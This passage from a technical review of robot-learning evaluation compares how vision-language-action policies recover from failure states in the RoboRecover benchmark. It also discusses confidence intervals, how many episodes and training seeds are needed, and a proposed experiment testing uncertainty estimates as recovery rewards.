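| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% | 59.5% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% | 70.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% | 67.1% |

All six policies succeed in at least 85.17% of attempts from normal starts, but the best succeeds in only 64.40% from recovery points. The ranking also changes. UnifoLM beats π0.5 by 4.7 percentage points from normal starts but trails it by 16.4 points from recovery points. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

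The size of the drop is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues selected the states for difficulty, so 64.40% isn't the chance that π0.5 recovers from a typical mistake. Four VLAs made five attempts each from every candidate state, and the researchers kept only states with 2 to 18 successes in the 20 attempts. They also discarded deviations that the policy corrected by itself.

The ranking also depends on which policies produced the failures in the test. Cosmos-Policy leads on unprovoked failures, but 12 of the 42 came from π0.5 and none from Cosmos-Policy. Without those 12, π0.5 recovers in about 69% of attempts and Cosmos-Policy in 62%. Most of the other LIBERO test points come from attempts in which the researchers added random noise to the robot's movements, and 31 come from attempts in which people steered the robot into trouble.

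### What the results say about VLAs

A high score on LIBERO evidently doesn't show that a VLA can correct its own mistakes. In *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026), a program with no learned control policy succeeded in 88.7% of LIBERO attempts just by looking up similar moments in the demonstrations. This suggests that success from normal starts needs little beyond the demonstrated movements, which may not include any corrections.

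Most of the failures from recovery points are also avoidable. From 199 of the 200 LIBERO points, at least one of the six policies succeeded at least once, and a human operator succeeded in 82% of 50 cases.

When π0.5 started from a more familiar situation, 30 steps before the recovery point, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. But the simulator also put the objects back where they were, which a physical robot can't do by retracing its path. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) avoids this reset. Before starting, the VLA generates images of how the task should look at later stages, and after a failure it aims for one of them. This raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% on a version of LIBERO with deliberate failures, but the researchers timed the recovery to match each failure, so they didn't test failure detection.

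Testing an agent's robustness to altered starting conditions is a poor substitute for testing its recovery. Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% and Fast-WAM 51.5% in published results on *LIBERO-Plus*, but the two perform about equally from RoboRecover's recovery points.

It is unclear what makes a VLA good at recovering. Li and colleagues suggest that varied training data and planning in subtasks may help π0.5 recover, but on RoboTwin, π0.5 had the lowest success rate of six policies both from normal starts (34.50%) and from recovery points (32.60%). The best policy there, LingBot-VA, fell from 83.75% to 59.50%. RoboRecover scores only whether a policy completes the task, so a policy that corrects its mistake and then fails at something else gets no credit for the correction.

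### How many episodes are enough

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is only an estimate. For a measured rate p̂ over n independent episodes, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, whose ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With z = 1.96, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

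| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better. If one method succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and another in 88, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in favour of the first to 18 in favour of the second. An engineer needs about 900 episodes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement in success rate from 80% to 85%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for resolving differences smaller than 10 points, but 100 is too few for most such differences. With 100 episodes per policy and success rates near 50%, the uncertainty in the difference between two policies is about 14 points either way.

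Tests on physical robots are often much smaller. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. Despite the gap of nearly 19 percentage points, there is an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

The formula also assumes independent episodes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, points out that each job depends on the state left by earlier ones, so the whole run should count as one observation. Repeated attempts from the same starting state aren't independent either. π0.5 made five attempts from each of 200 LIBERO points in RoboRecover, for a total of 1,000. Li and colleagues correctly treated the 200 points as independent units, and their interval of 59.2% to 69.5% is about as wide as one from 330 independent attempts.

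### Training seeds

Testing a trained agent for more episodes can't show whether training would work again. A *seed* sets the random choices made during training, such as the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions. Suppose an engineer retrains an ant with five seeds and tests each result for 100 episodes. Four of the ants always recover and one never does, so there are 400 recoveries in 500 episodes. Treating all the episodes as independent gives an interval of 76% to 83% for the recovery rate. But only four of the five training runs worked, so the interval for the chance that the next run works is 38% to 96%.

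Results averaged over five seeds can be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs on HalfCheetah that differed only in their random seeds. Averaging them in two groups of five gave significantly different learning curves.

Later measurements give a rough idea of how many seeds are needed. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

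For a seed-to-seed standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ between two methods, the standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies a calculation of this kind to reinforcement learning for language models and arrives at 16 seeds for a 5-point difference and about 100 for a 2-point one. Those numbers correspond to a σ of about 5 points. Robots may vary more or less than that.

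The five seeds in *LaMOuR* cover only part of the variation, because Kim and colleagues trained the original policy five times and used only the best one as the starting point for retraining. The results therefore don't show how well recovery would work from a different original policy.

### A direct test of uncertainty as a guide

Kim and colleagues attribute SeRO's failures on the humanoid and the chair to uncertainty estimates that get worse in complex environments. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would measure whether states with lower uncertainty are fewer steps from a valid state, and whether this remains true as the task gets harder.

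The number of steps has to be determined without the uncertainty estimate. An engineer could train several recovery policies with hand-written rewards, restart each one many times from every test state, and take the lowest typical number of steps. Using several policies reduces the risk of favouring one way of getting up.

*Kendall's tau* then measures how well an estimator orders the states. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a humanoid has these scores:

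| Pose | Steps to a valid state | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 30 | 0.90 |
| On its hands | 20 | 0.95 |
| Kneeling | 10 | 0.93 |
| Half standing | 5 | 0.40 |

Four of the six pairs are in the right order and two are not, so tau is 0.33. A perfect order gives 1, and a random order gives about 0. The engineer should also record how often the score improves from one step to the next during successful recoveries, because learning depends on those small changes.

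The tests should get harder in one respect at a time. The engineer could lengthen the recovery by starting the humanoid half standing, then kneeling, then on its hands, then lying down. A second series could enlarge the state and action spaces by adding progressively more motorised limbs to HalfCheetah, which SeRO can already turn over. Network size should stay fixed in both series and vary only in a separate one.

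At each level, the engineer would retrain agents with rewards from Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and a distance in the policy's feature space. A control group would receive a reward based on the measured number of steps. The engineer should scale all the rewards to the same numerical range and use the simulator to determine when the agent is back. The groups would then differ only in how their rewards rank the states.

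| Result as the task gets harder | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Every estimator's order gets worse, and only the control group still recovers | Kim and colleagues' explanation is probably right |
| Only dropout's order gets worse, and agents with the other rewards recover | The fault lies in SeRO's estimator, not in uncertainty generally |
| The order stays good, but agents with uncertainty rewards fail | Something other than the order of the states causes the failure |
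| The control group fails too | The task is too hard for this kind of training, whatever the estimator |

Ten seeds per group would be enough to detect a large effect. If all ten agents recover with one reward and none with another, the 95% intervals for the recovery rate are 72% to 100% and 0% to 28%. Each series needs 160 training runs, for four rewards, four levels and ten seeds. At 4 million steps per run, as for LaMOuR's humanoid, that is 640 million steps. *CRAX* simulates a humanoid at up to 340,000 steps per second on one GPU, so the simulation could take as little as half an hour, though training the networks would take much longer.
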